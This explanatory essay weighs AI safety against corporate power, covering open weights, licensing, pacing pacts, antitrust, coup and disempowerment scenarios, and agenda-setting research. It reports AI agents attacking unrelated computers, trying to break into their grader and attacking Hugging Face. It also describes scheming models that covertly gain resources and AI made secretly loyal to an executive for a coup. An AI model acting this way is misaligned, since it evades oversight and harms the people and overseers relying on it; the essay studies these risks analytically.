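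People with money at stake can also gain from reassuring others about AI. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, one of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The other two, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are very worried, and Hinton left Google to say so. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

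This is good evidence that the worry did not start in corporate marketing departments. It is weaker evidence that the worry is correct, because researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, so 1,580 answers represent far fewer than 1,580 independent judgements. Coxon's resignation is also weaker evidence that the worry is correct. Giving up his shares made it hard to call him a salesman, but he mostly reported what his colleagues believe. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, and that he feared what the race would do later.

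People can rely less on anyone's character when outsiders can inspect the records. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that METR found OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. These incidents do not prove that a later system will kill anyone, but they happened regardless of any wish Amodei may have to sell shares.

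It is reasonable to give a warning much less weight when the speaker profits from it and offers only their word. The speaker's interest should matter less when people with no stake, or with an opposing one, reach the same view for different reasons, or when anyone can check the evidence. It should also matter more in judging the remedy than the danger, because a company may know a great deal about what its models can do and still propose the rule that suits it best.

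Burry, Kinzinger and Alexander offer no measurements of whether the public reasons this way when told that a warning is self-serving. (The research firm Engagious has studied the related question of how executives do as messengers.) In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun gives her impression that the American left long distrusted safety advocates because it saw them as members of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. That would be an example of the first mechanism. But she thinks this changed in the late summer of 2026, when anger about data centres and companies merged with fear of misaligned agents, and she credits Senator Bernie Sanders with persuading many people that the risk was not a marketing tactic. If she is right, distrust of the companies and concern about safety grew together, though the break-in could have raised both.

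### Open weights

The second mechanism is that the two concerns call for different remedies, which conflict most directly over limits on open weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so someone worried only about safety would want to stop developers from publishing those of the most capable models. But publication also lets a hospital or a small firm run its own model instead of renting one from OpenAI, which is why someone worried only about corporate power would favor it. The American Conservative argues that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to companies such as Anthropic. The Dossier describes hostility to them as part of a "capture-and-control play" by people who want to be permanent gatekeepers.

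A partial compromise would let developers publish any model that independent testers had not found dangerous in a few defined areas, such as help with biological weapons. This would leave most open models unrestricted and stop companies from citing safety to block a harmless rival. The conflict would remain for models that fail the tests, because the most capable models are the ones that challengers most want to copy and that most worry safety advocates. Regulated access, in which the developer keeps the weights but has to serve competitors and researchers on fair terms, would help a little but still leave them dependent on the developer.

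### Licences for frontier developers

Amodei had argued for something close to licensing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) compares the scheme to how governments certify aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those grounds. In a second essay on pacing, published at the end of November, he extended the idea to the period before release. According to Hot Air's summary, the government could also block internal training and use.

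Someone worried only about safety would welcome that extension, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model OpenAI had not released. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi adds that Amodei presents his principles as a minimum, so a stricter law would not contradict them.

A person worried only about corporate power would ask who can afford the licence and who decides. In *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, Goble (2026) shares Kinzinger's worry about moats and points out that entry is already expensive. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, counted more than $20 billion invested through partnerships between the big cloud providers and leading AI developers.

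A threshold on computing power, like the one in Biden's executive order, would exempt small firms, and a firm that can pay for a frontier training run can probably pay for the tests. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for rules that spare smaller companies. To address both safety and corporate power, the regulator would also have to choose the testers, charge the companies for their work, publish the criteria and license anyone who passes. The harder disagreement is over the testers' independence. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and an evaluator with a contract that large has an obvious reason to keep its client happy.

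### Agreements to slow down

If one company slows down alone, it may lose its place to a less careful rival. Someone worried only about safety therefore wants the leading companies to slow down together, and soon. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. Such a pause looks like a cartel to someone worried only about corporate power, because competitors are agreeing to make less of their product.

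American law tends to support the second view. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pact to slow AI as a restriction on output or innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research only partly protect the companies. Amodei knew this and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

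Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google within a week, claiming that the companies had already made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Their lawyers built the complaint from public statements by the companies' executives (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

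The plaintiffs in the antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google agree that AI development needs to slow down, but they object to a private pact among the companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes them calling such a pact a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer warned that AI could kill everyone if companies control safety through deals among themselves. The plaintiffs' remedy could still delay a slowdown if it makes the companies afraid to talk to one another.

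The request for a waiver met opposition in Washington too. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller firms who feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies. The Trump administration raised the same objection, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Antitrust specialists have looked for something in between. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of unnamed experts. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the competition agencies, such as a letter in which the Justice Department states in advance whether it would challenge a particular arrangement. One objected to weighing lost competition against safety at all, citing a Supreme Court case in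 which professional engineers unsuccessfully defended their ban on competitive bidding as a protection for public safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption a ruse but think that safety talks can go ahead without it.

The cleaner solution is for the government to set the limit itself. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and the law also binds firms that would never have joined a pact. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a safety group, suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. But passing a law takes time, and a limit on the speed of AI research is hard to enforce. The New Indian Express observes that, from outside, a data centre training an AI model's successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors would need access to the companies' systems, which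 people worried about corporate power and people worried about safety both have reason to want.

### Breaking up large firms

People worried about corporate power might want to separate cloud companies from the AI developers they finance, or split a dominant developer in two. They can draw on a long antitrust tradition. Goble cites Standard Oil and the break-up of AT&T, but stresses that American law does not make size itself illegal.

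Someone worried only about safety may dread the breakup of an AI company. It would add another competitor to the race and another set of model weights to guard, and it might divide the team that understood the old company's models. But the same person could also fear a company so rich that no regulator dares to stop it.

How a breakup affects safety depends largely on what it separates. Forcing a cloud company to sell its stake in an AI developer reduces the power of both without creating a new frontier developer. It might also help inspectors, because a cloud provider with no share in the profits has less reason to overlook a suspicious training run. Splitting a developer is riskier, but a court could first require safety tests and secure storage of the model weights at each successor. These are arguments about how to design a breakup, and no experiment has tested them.

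The four cases show that remedies for corporate power can conflict with remedies for safety, most of all when the proposal is to open model weights or split up developers. They don't show that lawmakers have chosen one kind of remedy at the expense of the other. Only the record of enacted laws could show that, and the commentators who fear it is happening don't measure it.

### Suspicion as a demand for proof

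Critics of the companies can reply that suspicion of corporate power makes safety warnings stronger. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse and is glad he is saying so, but argues that nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank regulators, and Karpf answers that bank regulators matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. On this view, scrutiny of corporate power leads to a stricter safety regime than the company offered.

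Bayes' rule supports him. An inspector with full access and no stake in the company makes false alarms much harder to raise, so a warning that survives the inspection should shift even a hostile listener's beliefs. False reassurance also becomes harder to give.

The reply works only if critics would accept some inspector. Those who object to METR's ties can ask for a public agency, evaluators with different funders, or several teams that check one another's work, any of which would improve the evidence. But a critic who treats all expertise in AI safety as proof that someone belongs to Amodei's circle rules out everyone qualified to inspect.

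## In what ways are the two concerns linked?

Corporate power and dangerous AI may make each other worse, even where their remedies conflict. A company that answers to nobody may build AI carelessly, and AI that can do most human work may give its owner more power than any company has now. Companies also make some of their riskiest decisions out of public view, and one such decision could lead to a system that nobody controls, or to a few people controlling everyone else. If these links are real, someone who works on one problem is partly working on the other.

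### How corporate power could make AI less safe

Sharma and Monalisa point out that every company in a race can regard itself as responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible. Suppose two companies can each spend six more months testing a model or release it at once. An early release is worth $50 billion in extra business, but it adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company, which is worth $1 trillion. The expected cost to the company is $10 billion, so it releases early, and its rival reasons the same way. Neither has counted the harm to anybody else. (If the disaster killed everyone, the executives would die too, which ought to slow them down. It won't if they think their rival will take the same risk whatever they do.)

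These two companies cut corners because neither can restrain the other, so corporate power isn't quite the cause of such a race. A monopolist would have nobody to race against. But the companies' power over everyone else keeps the race going. A government could end it by making both do the six months of testing, unless they are strong enough to block the law.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, drew a diagram of causes like these. On the left are the effects of existing AI on social media, on cybersecurity, and on relations between states, companies and citizens. On the right are sources of existential risk, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and unaligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals differ from people's. Coloured arrows connect the two sides, and many of them pass through what the philosopher Toby Ord calls risk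 factors. A risk factor would not destroy humanity's prospects by itself, but it makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. Two of the paths bear on corporate power and safety:

- AI strengthens technology companies relative to states → the companies lobby more effectively → governments make worse decisions about existential risks in general.
- AI raises tension between states → the states race to develop it → developers neglect safety → unaligned AGI becomes more likely.

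Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram has no arrow for the race between companies. Its lobbying path never reaches unaligned AGI directly, and the path that does starts with rival governments. In their text, published in August 2022, before ChatGPT, they do say that companies may arguably be racing already, and that a race between states or companies could lead to corners being cut on safety right up to the development of AGI. The case for adding that arrow is stronger now that Amodei himself says commercial competition makes the risks worse.

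Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's example of a company standing up to a government comes from Australia, which proposed in 2021 to make online platforms pay for the news they distribute. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the parties reached an agreement. This is good evidence that a large company can make regulation difficult for a state, but the dispute had nothing to do with dangerous AI. The arrows in the diagram also don't show how strong each effect is. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively conclude that relations between states deserve the most research, because these relations affect five of the six sources of risk, which counts against putting companies at the centre.

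Corporate power could also contribute to a catastrophe more slowly. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his worries about extinction "are different" from the concerns of Timnit Gebru, the founder of the DAIR Institute, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues against this separation. People usually imagine a decisive catastrophe, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence ends or cripples humanity. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

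Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. A handful of technology conglomerates control AI, the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. Deepfakes and surveillance have destroyed public trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that are too busy at home to cooperate slide into war.

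In this story, companies that hoard wealth and resist taxes help make society too fragile to survive the attack. The last step is the hardest to believe, because earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But the world economy recovered from COVID-19, and connectedness better explains how a crisis could reach everyone than why the damage would be permanent.

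### How AI could concentrate power

Concentration of power is the gathering of economic, political or coercive power by a few companies, states or individuals. It is broader than corporate power, since a general with no stake in any company could concentrate power by taking over a country with an army of robots.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research organisation, examines takeovers of this kind. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. AI could remove this obstacle in several ways. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. Somebody could build systems that appear to serve an institution while secretly serving him. Or a few people could keep to themselves the AI that is best at hacking, weapons design and strategy. A coup that starts inside a company might go like this:

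1. The chief executive replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that follow his orders.
2. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to its successor.
3. The company gets so far ahead that no outside auditor has AI good enough to find the hidden loyalty.
4. The armed forces adopt robots and drones that run on the company's AI.
5. The chief executive orders the machines to seize the government.

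In another scenario, an antitrust case sets off the coup. The government tries to break up an AI company that has become a huge industrial monopoly, and its chief executive has his robot workforce make thousands of tiny drones to use against officials.

Solving alignment would not prevent people from using AI to seize power, and might make it easier, because an AI system that reliably does what its operator wants would help with a coup too. Leaving alignment unsolved would not prevent a coup either. Someone might stage one with AI that only pretends to be loyal, and Forethought thinks that such a coup might well succeed for a while. If the AI then took power for itself, a human power grab would have led to a loss of human control. Auditing models for hidden goals helps guard against both dangers, because auditors may find such goals whether a plotter planted them or they arose by accident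 in training.

Other precautions involve a trade-off. A company worried about misuse might let only a few senior people use its most dangerous models, but this exclusive access could help them stage a coup. Forethought therefore wants several independent groups to have access. Surveillance involves a similar trade-off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that better surveillance could catch a bioterrorist or a group plotting a coup, but it also describes how AI could help a regime stay in power.

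These scenarios are still hypothetical. Forethought said in April 2025 that each risk factor required AI far more capable than any that existed then. Researchers had already trained models to hide their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.

AI might also take power away from most people without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60 percent of America's GDP goes to labour, and about 70 percent is consumer spending. Governments also need people to pay taxes and serve in the army.

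If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, companies will replace their workers or lose out to competitors that do. People then earn less, so their spending has less influence over what the economy produces, and strikes become ineffective. AI companies use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes them wealthier still. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is often the case with governments funded by oil. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over the economy and government. In the worst version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

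Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would move the problem to the state. Citizens would rely on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on them and would gain economic leverage over its voters.

Corporate power sustains this process but did not start it, since a considerate company would face the same pressure to automate as a ruthless one. The companies' owners might not end up in charge, either. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems that make decisions too quickly, and on too large a scale, for anyone to supervise. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent or event.

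A critique of these gradual scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument for gradual disempowerment depends heavily on this assumption, because if progress stalled while companies still needed most of their workers, people would keep much of the leverage they are predicted to lose.

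### Decisions that nobody outside can check

A company can use an AI system for its own work without offering it to anyone else. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* and expect it to become more common. A model that can do AI research helps its owner build a better one, so the leading company pulls further ahead and has good commercial reasons to keep its best model to itself.

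They describe two ways this could go wrong. In one, the model is scheming, meaning it covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. Staff who don't know this use it to automate research on its successors, or even to replace safety researchers, and it gains access to more and more of the company's resources. In the other, research speeds up so much that the company gains enormous economic and political power before any government notices. An inspector with access to the company might catch either problem.

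At least where control is concerned, this link has support from a real incident as well as from scenarios. An unreleased model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a rule that applied only to released products would have missed it. There is no comparable known case of a company using a hidden model to gather political power, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the worry is that outsiders would not find out.

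Some laws may already cover companies' internal use of AI. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that most use the word "deploy" in a way that could include internal use. They recommend that companies test models for scheming before their own staff use them, limit who has access, and share information about the models with selected government agencies. But these recommendations are addressed to the companies, and a chief executive with something to hide could ignore them. Sharma and Monalisa object that the public should not have to rely on employees such as Coxon to learn what is happening inside the companies. University researchers are poorly placed to provide this information instead, since they increasingly depend on the companies for access to advanced models and computing power.

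The inspector would also have to look for two different things, because a company could pass the safety inspection and still be a danger to democracy. A test for scheming checks how a model behaves when there are no signs that it is being watched, whereas catching an executive who is misusing a perfectly obedient model requires records of who used it and for what.

### Finding common ground

Academics were trying to bring the two camps together well before the quarrel of 2023. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that splitting the debate by time was a mistake because the two sets of concerns are connected. For example, the rules and agencies a government sets up for today's systems are the ones it will have when more powerful systems arrive.

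Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone thought that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused confusion. Their paper *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) separates four questions that people tend to combine: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The answer to one doesn't determine the others, so some concerns fit neither label. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, for instance, worry about extreme harm from fairly ordinary AI.

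*Bridging the gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, bases its proposal on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, one legislator might vote to let inspectors into AI companies because she fears scheming models, and another because he distrusts chief executives. They would not have to agree on how likely extinction is. This works only for policies that both of them want, so it would not help much with open weights. They might also disagree later, when the inspectors have a small budget and must decide what to inspect first.

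Kasirzadeh wants the regulators to be connected as well, because agencies that each handle one kind of risk may miss harm that builds up across several. Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they track risks to the whole banking system.

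### Is concentrated power the whole problem?

Some people who want the two camps to campaign together argue that the main harms of AI all come from concentrated power. On this view, biased software and a runaway superintelligence both arise because a few companies can impose risks on everybody else without permission. Campaigners then don't need to agree on whether superintelligence is coming, since they would oppose the same companies either way.

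The claim fits the race, the coups and the secret models fairly well, but it fits other cases badly. Kasirzadeh recounts a thought experiment, attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which a very capable AI system is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the proof. The request could come even from a public laboratory that an elected legislature funded after a long and open debate. The laboratory could have no shareholders or rivals, let outside inspectors see everything, and require its director to get a board's approval for any important decision.

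The usual argument that people could lose control of an AI system has two premises. A system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, and almost any final goal gives it reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. Neither premise depends on who owns the system. If both are true, a public laboratory can have the same accident as a private one when its staff make an honest mistake and inspectors miss it.

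A defender of the claim can reply that such a laboratory would be much less likely to have the accident, because nobody is rushing it. That is probably right, and it is a good reason to curb the race. But unaccountable power is then only one cause of accidents among several. If alignment is hard enough, a careful and accountable laboratory will get it wrong too, so it needs better methods for testing and controlling AI.

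The defender might instead say that the accident is itself a concentration of power, since the machine ends up with all of it. This answers the counterexample, but only because "power" now covers every way AI could do great damage. The claim is then no longer a reason to oppose companies in particular, and the laboratory's engineers would still have to solve the technical problem.

Public ownership doesn't prevent deliberate abuse either. In Forethought's most detailed scenario, the American government merges frontier AI development into a single Project Prometheus and appoints a Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him, makes all later systems secretly loyal to him, and eventually has combat robots surround the White House. Reeves gains this power through a government project rather than a company, and a campaign to take AI away from companies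 might have helped him do so. Forethought advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

Small firms with little power can also cause harm, for example by selling a biased tenant-screening tool. Corporate power probably contributes to many of the harms that worry each camp, so curbing it could make AI safer. But some harms would remain even if every AI company answered to the public.

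Two problems can compete for attention even if they share a cause. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram, an arms race makes unaligned AGI more likely and also diverts resources from dealing with existential risks. They compare this to COVID-19, when some writers feared that the pandemic was drawing attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation. Corporate power and safety could compete in the same way. An editor, a committee or a foundation could accept that the two are connected and still have to choose between them.

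## Is attention to public issues zero-sum?

The distraction argument and the reverse claim both assume that when one issue gains attention, another loses some. Researchers have tested this for decades on issues such as war, recession and the environment. They have often found that issues compete for attention, but they have also found cases in which attention to one issue raised attention to a related one. The results depend on which issues they compare and, to a surprising degree, on how they measure attention.

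### How news coverage ranks issues

Agenda-setting theory holds that the news media have more influence over what people think about than over what they think. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), tested this during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, to name the key issues regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also took political coverage from nine newspapers, magazines and newscasts that served the town and sorted it by topic, such as foreign policy, law and order, and civil rights.

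The voters' priorities correlated almost perfectly with the coverage, at 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is the maximum. McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters who already leaned towards a candidate had simply picked up what their own side was talking about. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about their preferred party.

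McCombs and Shaw said that these correlations did not prove that the media set the voters' agenda. Editors might have been following their readers, but this is hard to believe here because none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill and five were national. Later research covered longer periods. McCombs reports a correlation of 0.78 between news magazines' coverage and Gallup polls across the 1960s. Weaver (2004) says some of the strongest evidence comes from German studies that followed coverage and opinion for months.

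This evidence suggests that coverage affects which issues people consider important, but it doesn't show that issues take attention from one another, because rankings don't measure total concern. If people became twice as concerned about every issue, the ranking would stay the same. If they became more concerned about only one, others could fall in rank even though people were as concerned about them as before. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that the early studies had assumed a zero-sum process without saying so, and that later studies of single issues had dropped the assumption without testing it.

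### Why attention might be limited

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk treated public attention as a scarce resource that social problems compete for in the media and other public arenas. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can deal with at once. A problem that grows in one arena tends to grow in others, because the arenas influence one another, but it needs continuing drama to stay prominent.

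As a result, attention is very uneven. Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes a summary of their model in which a few problems become famous, professionals and activists keep some public attention on a larger number, and most stay on the margins.

Zhu wrote that an American network newscast at the time had about 22 minutes, excluding advertisements, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and that the front page of the New York Times usually had seven or eight. Cable channels and newsletters had increased the volume of news, but he saw little evidence that they had increased the number of issues covered. In any case, he thought the audience's own limits mattered most, because people still had only 24 hours in a day and could concentrate on only a few things.

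Zhu also took up Hilgartner and Bosk's idea that concern for others is limited. People attend first to problems that affect them directly, and may have little "surplus compassion" left for the rest. On this view, AI safety and corporate power may both get less attention than more personal problems. A translator who is losing clients to AI could be less concerned about both runaway systems and monopolies because she is worried about the rent.

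### Zhu's zero-sum model

Zhu turned the idea of a limited audience into an equation. Let *P* be the percentage of people who name an issue as the country's most important problem, and let *M* be the number of news stories about it. For each competing issue *i*, let *Q*ᵢ be the percentage who name that issue and *N*ᵢ the number of stories about it. The change in *P* from one week to the next is then:

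Δ*P* = *b* Σ(*M* × *Q*ᵢ) − *c* Σ(*N*ᵢ × *P*)

The values on the right come from the week before, Σ sums over all competing issues, and *b* and *c* measure how strongly news changes people's priorities. Zhu called the first part recruitment, in which stories about an issue draw in people who had been worried about something else. The second part is defection, in which stories about other issues draw people away.

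A hypothetical country has only two issues. Last week, 20 percent of people named AI safety and 30 percent named corporate power, and there were 50 stories about safety and 20 about corporate power. If *b* and *c* are both 0.001, safety gains 0.001 × 50 × 30 = 1.5 percentage points and loses 0.001 × 20 × 20 = 0.4. Its share rises by 1.1 points and corporate power's falls by the same amount, because in this model everyone who starts naming one issue stops naming another.

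Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991. He counted stories on the front page of the New York Times and on the evening newscasts of ABC, CBS and NBC, and used 16 national polls to measure public opinion.

The deficit and the war drew public attention away from each other. The recruitment coefficients were 0.53 for deficit news and 0.47 for war news, so news about each issue was similarly effective at drawing people to it. The deficit gained attention around the federal government shutdown of October 1990, while the war gained attention after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August and again as American-led forces prepared to fight.

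By contrast, news about the deficit or the war made more people worry about the recession. Zhu attributed this to reporters, who often speculated about the damage to the economy when covering either subject. News about the recession had no statistically significant effect on concern about the deficit or the war.

Zhu concluded that competition was the norm, since four of the six relationships went in the predicted direction. But two of those four, the effects of recession news, were insignificant, so only one pair of issues firmly supports his conclusion. He also had far fewer polls than weeks, and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between the polls. The three issues accounted for only 40 percent of answers to the polls, so the model would miss a shift in someone's worries from the deficit to crime. Zhu acknowledged this last problem, and warned that a pattern in national totals might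 not hold for individuals.

### Has the limit changed?

Three years later, Maxwell McCombs and Zhu looked at how Americans had answered the question about the country's most important problem since the 1950s. They separated three properties of an agenda, which Camargo, John and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda in Public Opinion and News Media*, define as follows:

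- Capacity is the number of issues on the agenda at any one time.
- Diversity is how evenly people spread their attention across those issues.
- Volatility is how quickly issues move on and off the agenda.

McCombs and Zhu found that diversity and volatility had both increased by the 1990s. Jill Edy and Patrick Meirick's update also found greater diversity, but little change in volatility. Neither result means that the public can handle more issues than it used to, because people can spread a fixed amount of attention more evenly. Diversity does affect which issues lose attention, since a new issue can take a little from many others on a diverse agenda but has to take most of it from the dominant issue when there is one.

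Camargo and colleagues measure diversity with the effective number of issues, 2ᴴ, where *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* and *p* is each issue's share of attention. The effective number is five when five issues get equal attention, and close to one when a single issue gets nearly all of the attention.

People may also differ in how many issues they can care about at once. Conference notes on snurb.info describe a survey of 725 people in Spain, about half of whom let researchers track their online activity. People who consumed more news online named more issues as important, even after the researchers controlled for political interest and how often people followed the news. The causation could run the other way, since people with more concerns may read more news. But if news can increase the number of issues people care about, someone who reads about a dangerous AI system may not have to stop caring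 about monopolies. Meirick and Edy (2019), in *Consensus without focus*, argue that news might broaden the public's agenda in this way, by getting people to share concerns about problems they have never experienced themselves.

In the longest test of competition between issues, however, Peng and Zhu found that issues mainly competed. In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (2022), they analysed Gallup's "most important problem" polls from 1958 to 2020 and found that the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed over that period, despite cable television and the internet.

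Issues involving materialist values, which are about economic and physical security, tended to compete for attention, while those involving postmaterialist values, such as self-expression and having a say in decisions, were more likely to rise together. It isn't clear how this applies to AI. Protection from dangerous systems sounds materialist and the demand for a say in what companies build sounds postmaterialist, but losing a job to a company's software involves both corporate power and economic security.

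### Which issues lose?

A limit on attention does not determine which issue loses attention when another gains it. *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda* (Jang and Park, 2017) borrows two terms from 1995 research by Hans-Bernd Brosius and Hans Mathias Kepplinger. "Killer" issues are newly dominant issues that crowd older "victim" issues out of the news. The distraction argument requires showing both that AI safety is a killer issue and that corporate power is one of its victims.

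In times of crisis, news about the economy and armed conflict has often crowded out news about the environment, but the effect can be brief. In the first year of the war in Ukraine, the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera neglected environmental subjects only for a while at the start. When its articles connected the war and the energy crisis to the environment, they more often presented the crisis as an opportunity for environmental policy than as an obstacle.

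Environmental issues seem to compete with one another much less. On the main public-service news programme on Swedish television, coverage of different environmental issues rose and fell together between 1961 and 2010, and intense coverage of one did not crowd out the others. Zhu cites a similar case from medicine, in which news about AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either unrelated or mutually reinforcing.

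These cases support the view that attention to AI's different dangers can rise together, if corporate power and safety are as closely related as two environmental problems. But the Swedish result doesn't rule out displacement. A general rise in interest in the environment could have increased coverage of every environmental issue, even if one still took some coverage from another. Unless the programme got longer, the extra airtime must also have replaced something else, perhaps coverage of other subjects.

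Issues also fade when no other issue crowds them out. Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public becomes interested in a problem and then bored with it, even if the problem has not changed much. If stories about AI monopolies decline six months after a big antitrust case, readers may simply be tired of them. A researcher who blames the decline on a safety scare has to show that coverage fell faster than it would have from the usual loss of interest.

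The internet ought to have weakened competition between issues, since websites have no page limit. Researchers can now test this by using computers to sort huge numbers of posts and articles by subject. CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022) reports that in 2013 Peng, Zhu and a group of computer scientists found issues competing on social media. The following year they added cooperation to their model and called the mixture "coopetition". Zhu, who proposed the zero-sum theory and directs CCR, a research centre, took part in much of this testing. Jang and Park, who worked independently, also found what looks like competition on Twitter and blogs, and suggested that the limit now comes more from people's minds than from the technology.

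### A worked example

Suppose that news outlets publish 1,000 stories about AI in an ordinary month. Of these, 100 are about safety and 200 about corporate power. Then a group of AI agents breaks into a hospital's computers, and in the following month the figures look like this:

| | Before | After | Change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI stories | 1,000 | 1,600 | +60% |
| Safety | 100 (10%) | 500 (31.25%) | +400% |
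| Corporate power | 200 (20%) | 260 (16.25%) | +30% |

The number of stories about corporate power and AI rose by 30 percent, but their share of AI coverage fell from 20 to 16.25 percent because AI coverage overall grew faster. Someone who fears distraction could cite the falling share and someone who doesn't could cite the rising count, but neither figure measures displacement.

Now suppose an antitrust trial against an AI company opened in the same month and, without the break-in, would have raised the number of stories about corporate power to 300. The break-in then displaced 300 − 260 = 40 stories. If the trial would have raised the number to only 240, the break-in added 20.

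Using either the share or the count means making an unstated guess about how many stories on corporate power would otherwise have run. Anyone who relies on the share assumes that corporate power would have kept its 20 percent of the 1,600 stories, or 320, so the actual 260 is 60 too few. Anyone who relies on the count assumes that there would have been 200, as in the month before, so 260 is 60 extra. The trial affects neither guess.

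The diversity of coverage doesn't show whether attention is zero-sum either. If all the other AI stories are counted as a single third topic, Camargo and colleagues' measure of diversity, the effective number of issues, rose from 2.2 to 2.7 in the same month that the number of corporate-power stories fell by 40.

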